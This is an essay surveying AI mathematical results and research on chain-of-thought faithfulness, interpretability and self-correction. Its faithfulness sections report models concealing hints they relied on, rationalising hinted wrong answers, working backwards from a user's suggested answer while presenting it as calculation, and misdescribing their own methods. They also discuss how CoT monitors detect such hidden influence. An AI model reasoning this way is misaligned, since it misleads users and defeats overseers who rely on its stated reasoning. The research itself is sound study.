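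Neither explanation works for the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved in May 2026. If someone places n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found that a cleverly scaled grid does slightly better, and he conjectured that nothing could do much better than that. More exactly, he thought that the largest possible number grows no faster than

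n^(1 + o(1))

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The model proved that this is false. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

According to OpenAI (2026), the model was general-purpose and had not been set up to search through proof strategies. The company was trying it on a collection of Erdős problems. Erdős's grid is connected with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory. Specialists in that field knew these tools well but were surprised that they settled a question about points on a plane.

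Most experts had also believed the conjecture. A system that only repeated what mathematicians write about the unit distance problem would have tried to prove the conjecture, so the training text probably pushed the model in the wrong direction. The disproof is therefore better evidence of reasoning than a proof of something everyone expected.

Specialists had also worked for years on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, the flat-sided shapes that generalise polygons and cubes to any number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and one can walk from any corner to any other along at most 6 − 3 = 3 edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the number of faces minus the number of dimensions is always enough. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recounts that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, with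 a path about 5% too long. That left the weaker conjecture that some polynomial in the two numbers is always enough.

Gil Kalai led an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried and failed to prove or disprove this weaker version. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026. It shows that there are polytopes whose longest necessary walks grow faster than any polynomial. On the same day, the company released a proof of the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, the subject of another of Kalai's collaborations.

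These are no longer isolated cases. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, in a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

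### Old techniques in new places

These proofs rule out recitation, and they make any simple version of the imitation hypothesis hard to believe. *GSM-Symbolic* defined logical reasoning as a process that uses logical steps to achieve a novel goal. A checked proof of an open problem consists of logical steps and achieves a novel goal, but it doesn't show whether the process that produced it was reasoning in this sense.

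Kambhampati's approximate retrieval may still describe the process, since most of the ingredients were already in the literature. For example, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports that a favourite technique of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative.

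Human mathematicians also reuse techniques, as Sauer says, and Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. But retrieving a technique isn't enough, because it has to fit the new problem and every condition for using it has to hold there. A process that fits such pieces together across a long proof, so that each step follows, has much of the structure that "reasoning" is supposed to refer to. If it does this for hundreds of problems in different fields, it also carries over to new cases. Calling this process retrieval doesn't rule out that it is reasoning.

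### What search could explain

A system might also succeed by trying many things and keeping whatever passes a check. Suppose one attempt in a thousand gives a correct proof. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of having at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

so a reliable checker can turn a very unreliable prover into a successful system. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that most of one prompt OpenAI released was there to make the model put in enough effort. It directed the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents.

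Search works only if good attempts are not too rare. If a proof required 100 choices between two options, blind guessing would get them all right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. So the model must supply most of the judgement, even if a checker supplies the rest. The amount of computation also seems too small for brute force. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation.

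Blind search would do best on problems that need only a single counterexample, because these can be easy to check. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample that disproved the Jacobian conjecture. It is a formula that fits into one social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains. But only 78 of the 372 results in the October release, or 21%, are counterexamples. djbinder counted a similar proportion among AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, slightly lower than the proportion among human results of the past decade.

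How much people contributed is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and add that outsiders often can't tell how far human experts steered the work. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results. It disclosed neither the prompt nor the amount of computation for the Hirsch disproof, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026).

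Adamczewski and Bloom therefore ran a controlled test. Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems, all open in August 2026, that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five AI systems each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300, no internet access and no human help. The systems had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. These scores may be too low, because a model could find a correct argument and still fail to translate it into Lean. The two successes show that a model can solve such problems without a human guide.

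### Hard theorems and easy questions

OpenAI's 372 problems came from about 4,000 that the model had tried, a success rate of roughly 9%. The model therefore failed on most of them, although the same rate on major open problems would be an astonishing record for a mathematician. Even among the released results, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and fourteen that needed repairs within days.

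Such failures do little harm in research, because someone can discard them and keep the successes. For the same reason, the successes are poor evidence of how often a model goes wrong on ordinary work. Solving open problems shows the best a system can do with several attempts and a checker, while the Alice problem tests whether a model correctly answers a question a child could solve every time it is asked.

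A system that can disprove the Hirsch conjecture can probably also answer how many sisters Alice's brother has. However, GPT-4 was nearly perfect on one version of that question and did very badly on another, so a single right answer is not enough to show that a model can solve this kind of problem. To find out, someone would have to write new versions with different families and numbers, and give each one to the current models many times.

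## Whether the written steps and the internal computation produce the answer

A right answer to the Alice problem doesn't show how a model reached it, and the steps that a reasoning model writes first may not show it either. The steps may produce the answer, as long multiplication on paper does. But the model's internal computation may also have determined the answer before the model wrote anything, and the model may then have written steps that lead to it.

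Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements: the steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and the text must include anything else that influenced the answer. A chain of thought can meet one requirement and fail another, so studies that seem to disagree about faithfulness have often tested different requirements.

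### Taking the steps away

The simplest way to test whether a chain of thought affects a model's answer is to remove it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They let the model write its steps, cut the text off after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what remained. If a model gives the same answer with or without the steps, the steps probably didn't produce it.

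The steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model did about as well on the science questions without steps. It scored 96% with or without them on the easiest set, whereas they raised its score on AQuA from 28% to 43%.

Written steps can also determine a model's answers while barely improving their accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing out steps raised the model's accuracy only from 42% to 43%, although its answers depended on the steps more than they did on any other task except AQuA.

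Lanham and colleagues tested two other ways the text might help. Writing more text gives a model more computation, whatever the text contains, but replacing the steps with rows of dots brought no gain. The exact wording might also carry hidden information, but paraphrased steps worked about as well as the originals. So where the steps helped this model, their content mattered.

Larger models relied less on their written steps for most tasks, as we would expect if they can do more without writing. Similarly, an adult asked to show how they added 7 and 5 will write down steps they didn't use to get 12.

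A model's written steps can match its answer even if the model took a shortcut from the question to the answer without using them. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore uses a stricter test than agreement. The researchers change the intermediate result so that it implies a different answer, and count a case as faithful only if the model's answer matches the intermediate result both before and after the change.

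A model can also reach the right answer despite an error in its written steps. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then adds up the sides using the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text.

### The hint test

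Removing written steps shows whether they affect the answer, but not whether something else affects it too. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested for other influences by showing GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose right answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for the next question. According to Barez and colleagues, this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led a model to a wrong answer, the model wrote a detailed argument for that answer.

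Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models developed this into what is now the standard test:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

The score is a simple fraction:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose steps mention the hint / all switched answers

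Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, a rate of 25%. This rate covers only the 200 switched answers, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of the model's reasoning is unfaithful. The hint influenced 150 of the 1,000 answers without being mentioned.

Some of Anthropic's hints were innocent, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. In others, Anthropic told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the more troubling hints, including those about unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and DeepSeek-R1's was 19%. The chains that didn't mention the hint were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

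In another experiment, researchers trained models by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. For example, a medical question asked which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint pointed to fish. The model wrote at length about why fish was correct without mentioning the hint. This is worse than only omitting the hint, because the reasons it gave were not the real ones. However, the training rewarded the answer regardless of the text, so it gave the model no incentive to mention the hint.

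Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave six kinds of hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion and 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

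In a keyword count, acknowledgements of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final responses. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but a final response is also a summary and may omit the hint for that reason. Either way, a user who sees only the final response will miss most of the acknowledgements.

These rates depend partly on the scoring method. In a second paper, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 chains of thought in three ways. Matching keywords gave a rate of 74.4%, combining keywords with a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge gave 69.7%. A ten-point difference between two studies with different judges may therefore be due to the judges rather than the models.

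Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on whether it has learned to treat such hints as worth mentioning. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A student may likewise have more reason to mention a note that misled them than one that helped.

### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats an incomplete account as a false one. No short text could list everything that influenced a computation spread across a whole network. They ran the test on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed. They then replaced each failed chain with three dots. For Llama-3.2-3B and one kind of hint, this changed the answer in 60% of cases, so in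 those cases the model had been relying on the chain even though the text omitted the hint.

A hint can influence the answer through the written steps even if they never mention it. Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours option C. The model may write arguments for C without mentioning the professor, and those arguments may then lead it to choose C. Researchers can test for this by giving the model the question without the hint, together with the steps it wrote when the hint was there. If the model still moves towards C, the steps carried the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints partly work this way. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* also argues that such chains are often not pure rationalisations after the fact.

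Their other argument is less convincing. They had models write many chains for the same question and found that, for Google's Gemma-3-4B, at least one chain in 16 mentioned the professor about 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that single chains omit the hint because of limited space. But if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%

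so the result is compatible with a model that leaves the professor out of almost nine chains in ten. A user normally sees only one chain. More attempts also made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares.

### Hints that take work to decode

A model can copy an answer from a hint without reasoning, so it does not need to mention the hint in its written steps. The test may therefore show how models behave when written steps are unnecessary. Anthropic raised this possibility, noting that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought.

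The research organisation METR tested the idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It collected mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve and gave them clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin sentence. METR first checked whether a model could decode each clue without writing anything. In 21,272 runs where it couldn't, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its decoding nor mentioned the clue.

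That standard is more lenient than Anthropic's. METR illustrates the difference with an imaginary model whose clue reads "7 + 8 × 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The dream is made up, but the model writes out all the arithmetic. Anthropic's standard requires a model to say that it is using a clue, and by that standard the tested models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues.

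The lenient result follows partly from logic, because a model that can't decode a clue without writing must do the decoding somewhere in the text. The more informative finding is that another model could read that decoding. This second model saw the steps but not the clue, and it detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the others.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found much the same in 11 more recent models. They took multiple-choice questions that the models could usually answer and added hints pointing to wrong options. Some hints stated the option outright. Others gave it as a small calculation, such as "(X + D) mod 4", where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. Here X is 23 and D is 3, so the result is 26 mod 4 = 2, which stands for C.

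They measured how much more often a model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint than it would have chosen that option with no hint. For plain hints, the increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, it was at most 5 points. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5.5's raw chain of thought, so part of its high figure could come from summaries that omitted the model's mention of the hint.

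Models evidently write out more than they need to, which complicates the explanation. In a second experiment, Dhoot and Hao measured how much each model needed written steps to decode various hints. Most needed them to find the remainder of a product such as 381 × 350, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. These two could have used such hints silently, but no model used any type of calculated hint silently more than 30% of the time. The extra writing is useful to anyone who reads the models' reasoning, but further training could remove the habit.

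The written steps are therefore a much better guide to how a model reached its answer on hard problems than on easy ones, because the text is part of the computation when the model can't get the answer without writing. If the model can get the answer without writing, the text may only describe how someone might have reached it.

### Letters shifted by thirteen places

Even steps that produce the answer may not amount to reasoning if they only follow a familiar template. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that chains of thought work only on problems similar to those in the training data. To control all the training data, they trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles alone. One rule shifts every letter by 13 places in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the last letter to the front. Applying the first rule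 and then the second turns APPLE into RNCCY, with NCCYR as the written intermediate step.

The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes models that did well on puzzles like those in training but failed when the puzzles changed. Models trained on one rule failed on another, and models trained only on four-letter words failed on words of three or five letters. Some added or removed letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

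The experiment shows that a network can learn to write correct steps without learning a rule that carries over to new problems. This is useful to know because nobody can be sure which problems are new to a commercial model. But a network that has seen only one rule has had no opportunity to learn what a rule is, and one that has seen only four-letter words has no evidence that length can vary. A large language model has seen a huge variety of rules and word lengths. The study's default model also had only four layers. The team tried other sizes too, but the lack of variety in training may matter more than size.

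Zhao and colleagues also report that a commercial Gemini model, when asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, correctly reasoned that 1776 was a leap year but then concluded that the founding year was a normal year. When The Decoder's reporter tried the question in August 2025, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered correctly.

Another experiment with a small model trained from scratch had the opposite result. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that generates school arithmetic problems and trained a network similar to GPT-2 on them. The network solved 99% of new problems of the same kind, and also did well on problems that needed more steps than any it had seen. Whether written steps carry over to longer problems therefore depends on what the model learns in training, and neither experiment can settle the question for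 language models in general.

### From Dallas to Austin

In all of these tests, researchers infer the process from text. They can also examine the network itself, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

A transformer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Linear probes can show that the activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers can block the path between two words and see whether the answer changes. They can also use patching, which copies activations from a run on one question into a run on another, and see whether the second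 run's answer changes to match the first question.

Individual numbers in a network rarely correspond to recognisable ideas. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to imitate the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The second network has millions of "features". Only a few are active at a time, and many stand for something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features activated which others on the way to an answer, then checked the result by changing features in the original model.

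In the best-known case, Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" without writing any intermediate steps. Claude may have looked up an association between Dallas and Austin, or it may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The researchers found features for Texas that became active after "Dallas", and others for naming a capital. Together these activated features for saying "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", and with features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". If Claude had relied only on a stored link between Dallas and Austin, it would have answered "Austin" each time, because the sentence still contained "Dallas". The answer depended on an intermediate step that also worked with other states, which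 is close to what reasoning means here.

Claude also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. So the model was reasoning by inference and recalling an association at the same time.

### Adding 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because that is the only number in the range that ends in 5.

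When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the trace showed that Claude had used a different one. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while its own method came from learning to predict numbers in text.

The path for the last digits relies partly on a memorised table, as does the school method, in which children learn by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. Combined with an estimate of size, the table works for sums that were not in the model's training data. The researchers also found the same last-digit features active when Claude was predicting the year of a journal volume. The text there contained no explicit sum, and a memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not have helped.

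Tracing can also show that a chain of thought only looks like a calculation. The researchers asked Claude for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said they had got 4. Claude couldn't compute the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times this is 4. The trace showed that it had found 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, Claude again wrote 0.8, but the trace showed that it had calculated the value, a difference that readers couldn't have seen in the written steps.

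These are selected cases from one model. The second network is an imperfect copy of the first, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions make the Dallas result convincing, but nobody knows how typical it is.

### Variables, relations and plans

Yang, Webb and colleagues (2025) looked in Llama-3.1-70B for abstract structure that could support reasoning with unfamiliar material (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*). They tested the model on simple patterns of arbitrary words. Given "lorn pib lorn" and "tav quo tav", for example, it should continue "mez dru" with "mez", because the pattern is ABA regardless of the words used.

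The researchers found three groups of attention heads that do this in stages. Heads in the early layers represent each word by its role, so "lorn", "tav" and "mez" all become something like A. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of roles and predict that another A comes next. Heads in the later layers look up which word has the role A in the current line. When the researchers patched activations so that words changed roles, the model's predictions changed accordingly. A system that only matched familiar words wouldn't need these roles. But ABA is a very simple rule, and finding variables in this task doesn't show that a model uses the same heads when it writes a proof.

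Solving an analogy also requires identifying a relation. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on items such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept an item only if the model knew both authors and did not give the right answer without the first pair. This removed the two easiest alternative explanations, ignorance and simple association.

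In the middle and upper layers, the models represented facts about the individual items whether or not they answered correctly, but they represented the relation, "author of", much more weakly when they failed. The researchers corrected up to 38.4% of the errors by replacing the first pair with one that had worked elsewhere. For the remaining errors, they copied activations from the second item ("Jane Austen") to the word "as", which corrected up to another 38.1%.

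These repairs help separate finding a relation from applying it, a distinction that was part of the dispute over Copycat. If a better example fixes the error, the model had probably failed to extract the relation. If fixing the error takes a transplant of activations, the model may have extracted the relation but not passed it on to be applied. By contrast, Lee and colleagues cite evidence that people mostly struggle to find the relation and apply it easily once they have it. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers report whichever combination of layers gave the largest improvement.

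They also compared stories that had the same plot but different subjects with stories that shared nouns but not the plot. Linear probes on the middle layers of a Qwen model distinguished the two kinds with an average accuracy of 82.9%. When the model chose the right story, its representations of the matching parts, such as water in one story and air in the other, also tended to line up. This resembles the one-to-one mapping in Gentner's theory, but the evidence is only correlational.

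Ye and colleagues found something like a plan in their small arithmetic model. Each problem defined many quantities in terms of one another, some of them irrelevant to the question. The model usually wrote solutions without unnecessary steps, which is hard to do by working through the problem in order. Before the model wrote its first step, a simple classifier could predict from its activations which quantities the solution would need. When the model calculated an unnecessary quantity, its activations had often encoded that quantity as necessary beforehand. So the written steps were part of the work, but they followed from preparation that never appeared in the text.

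### Four identical pairs of stockings

People also give reasons that were not the causes of their choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. GPT-3.5 similarly picked the answer in the usual position and argued for it on other grounds.

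In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say Tide, but they explained their choice by saying it was the best-known brand or the one their mother used. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour and instead report what would usually be a plausible cause. As evidence, they found that outsiders who were told about some of the experiments guessed the same reasons the participants had given.

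Claude's explanation of its addition fits this account well. Claude said that it carried the one, which is what anyone who has been to school would guess, and its answer included nothing more. Finding out whether models can ever report on their internal states better than this requires a different kind of test.

The comparison has limits. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are more reliable when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have helped to produce it, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help to produce it. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) adds that people sometimes explain themselves to convince others rather than to report causes, and developers who reward models for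 persuasive answers may encourage the same behavior.

A model's false explanation of how it reached an answer is poor evidence that no computation produced the answer. Claude was wrong about how it added 36 and 59, but it did add them, by a method that works for other numbers. People can likewise catch a ball while being wrong about how they do it. A plausible explanation is no better evidence that a computation produced the answer, since Claude wrote 0.8 both when it had calculated that number and when it had worked backwards from what the user wanted to hear.

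## Whether models can check and correct their own answers

Claude incorrectly described how it added 36 and 59, but a model that can't describe its method accurately may still be able to check its answer. Anyone who gets 95 can subtract 59 and see whether 36 is left, however they got the 95.

Models often have outside help checking their answers. A model that writes a program can run it and read the error message, and one that writes a proof can submit it to the proof checker Lean. Success with this help shows that the model can use feedback, but not that it would have noticed the error alone. In self-validation, the model has only the question and its own text. To improve its answer, it has to detect an error and then fix it, and it may be good at only one of these.

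### When a second look helps

Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right. When it reviews them, it spoils a share *b* of the right answers and mends a share *c* of the wrong ones. Its accuracy after the review is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

With a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and c = 0.3, accuracy falls to 0.78. The model mends errors at three times the rate at which it spoils right answers, but it has four times as many right answers to spoil. Review helps only if

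c / b > a / (1 − a)

which here means that c must be more than four times b. For a model that is right 95% of the time, c must be more than 19 times b, so a habit of reviewing that helps a weak model can harm a strong one.

Both rates depend on which answers the model flags as wrong. Suppose it flags 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and half of its second attempts are right in either case. That gives c = 0.3 and b = 0.1, as above. Halving the false alarms would raise the final accuracy to 0.82, even if the model got no better at correcting wrong answers. An outside signal that flagged the same share of wrong answers but no right ones would raise it to 0.86.

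### GPT-4 reviews its answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, then review the answer and answer again, up to twice. In one version, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. The questions came from GSM8K and from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

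| | First answer | After two unaided reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Huang and colleagues found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising, which kept it from changing right answers to wrong ones. Part of the resulting gain requires no skill at reviewing. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a system that is told its first choice is wrong and picks two of the others at random will find the right one half the time. GPT-3.5, using the answer key, corrected 57% of its errors on this test.

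The unaided results depended on the wording of the request. After one review, the accuracy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K with a prompt to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer. Asking a model to look for problems probably hints that there are some. Review should also be compared with other uses of the same computation. Taking the most common of nine GPT-3.5 answers raised accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%, while a debate among copies of the model reached only 83.0% with the same number of responses.

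These models are long out of date. Their main weakness seems to have been detecting errors, since a 2024 study found that models had trouble finding errors but could correct them if told where they were. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated that study's detection test, in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a flawed solution. GPT-4 found it in 17% to 62% of cases, depending on the kind of problem, and OpenAI's o3 found it in 64% to 92%. But another reasoning model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 25% on logical deduction, below GPT-4's 41%.

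### Failing again in the same way

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models from early 2025 on a more open-ended task. The models had to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Each new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published item.

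In each of 64 sessions, a model wrote four items and other language models judged them. The first model then explained why the rejected items had failed, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, and the models fixed about 27% of the rejected items. Because the judges had already identified the failures, the sessions didn't test whether a model could find its own errors, only whether it could fix them.

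When a retry failed, it repeated the earlier kind of fault 85% of the time, but some faults were so common that chance alone would have produced about 75%. Trying again without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. This is stronger evidence that the models did not understand their faults, because a model that did should have done better with advice. In one session, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about a spreading patch of lily pads and incorrectly stated that it was not part of the test. On the retry, it defended the riddle and chose it again. Metacat, by contrast, can respond to repeated failure by suppressing the theme that its failures share.

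The reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the others. However, the judges agreed only moderately with people, and any one of the three judges could reject an item. Some of the repeated faults may therefore have been repeated mistakes by the judges.

### The same mistake in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because nothing prompts it to object. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply of its own that already gives the answer as 3. The measure is

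blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, where negative means that a model corrected its own errors slightly more often than the user's.

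Training data probably explains much of this. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training datasets. The typical example contained none in ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two datasets of text by reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 examples from reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on mathematical errors even though nearly all of those examples were about other subjects.

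Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89% on average, without any additional training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. The models must already have been able to work out the right answers. But "wait" usually comes before an objection, so the word may have signalled that something was wrong. Every item in the test contains an error, so the test measures c but not b. A model that treated everything as wrong after "Wait" could do well on this test and still change its right answers to wrong ones.

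Tsui acknowledges that the design also can't separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of where it appears, since the model starts a new message in one version and continues an old one in the other. The 64.5% applies to planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The models may have been unable to catch the rest whether they were presented as the user's errors or their own.

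### Errors planted in a chain of thought

Von Recum and colleagues tested whether nine open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, could recover from changes to their own reasoning. They used 600 competition problems that all nine models had solved. They interrupted each chain of thought at one of five points, edited it in one of seven ways and had the same model continue eight times. The edits included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a passage from Wikipedia and the start of an unrelated chain of thought. A model counted as recovering if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

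Most models nearly always recovered. When the edit came 30% of the way through the chain, Alibaba's QwQ-32B recovered 99.3% of the time, a model with 8 billion parameters 94.0% and the smallest model 65.3%. Early edits did more harm than late ones. QwQ-32B still recovered 97.1% of the time when it continued the smallest model's edited chains, so the continuing model's ability seems to matter more than the quality of the chain it starts from.

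These rates show that a planted error seldom ruins the answer, but they don't show that the model noticed the error. All the models had already solved these problems, so they could have ignored the edit and solved them again. Some of the planted errors may also not have been errors. In the paper's printed example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times that number. The "wrong" step, written by another language model, correctly sets the new number equal to 500 plus the original and to 12 less than nine times the original.

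The false facts are better evidence. In the same problem, the researchers inserted the claim that nine times any two-digit number is ten less than the number with a 5 in front. The model continued "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the correct equation.

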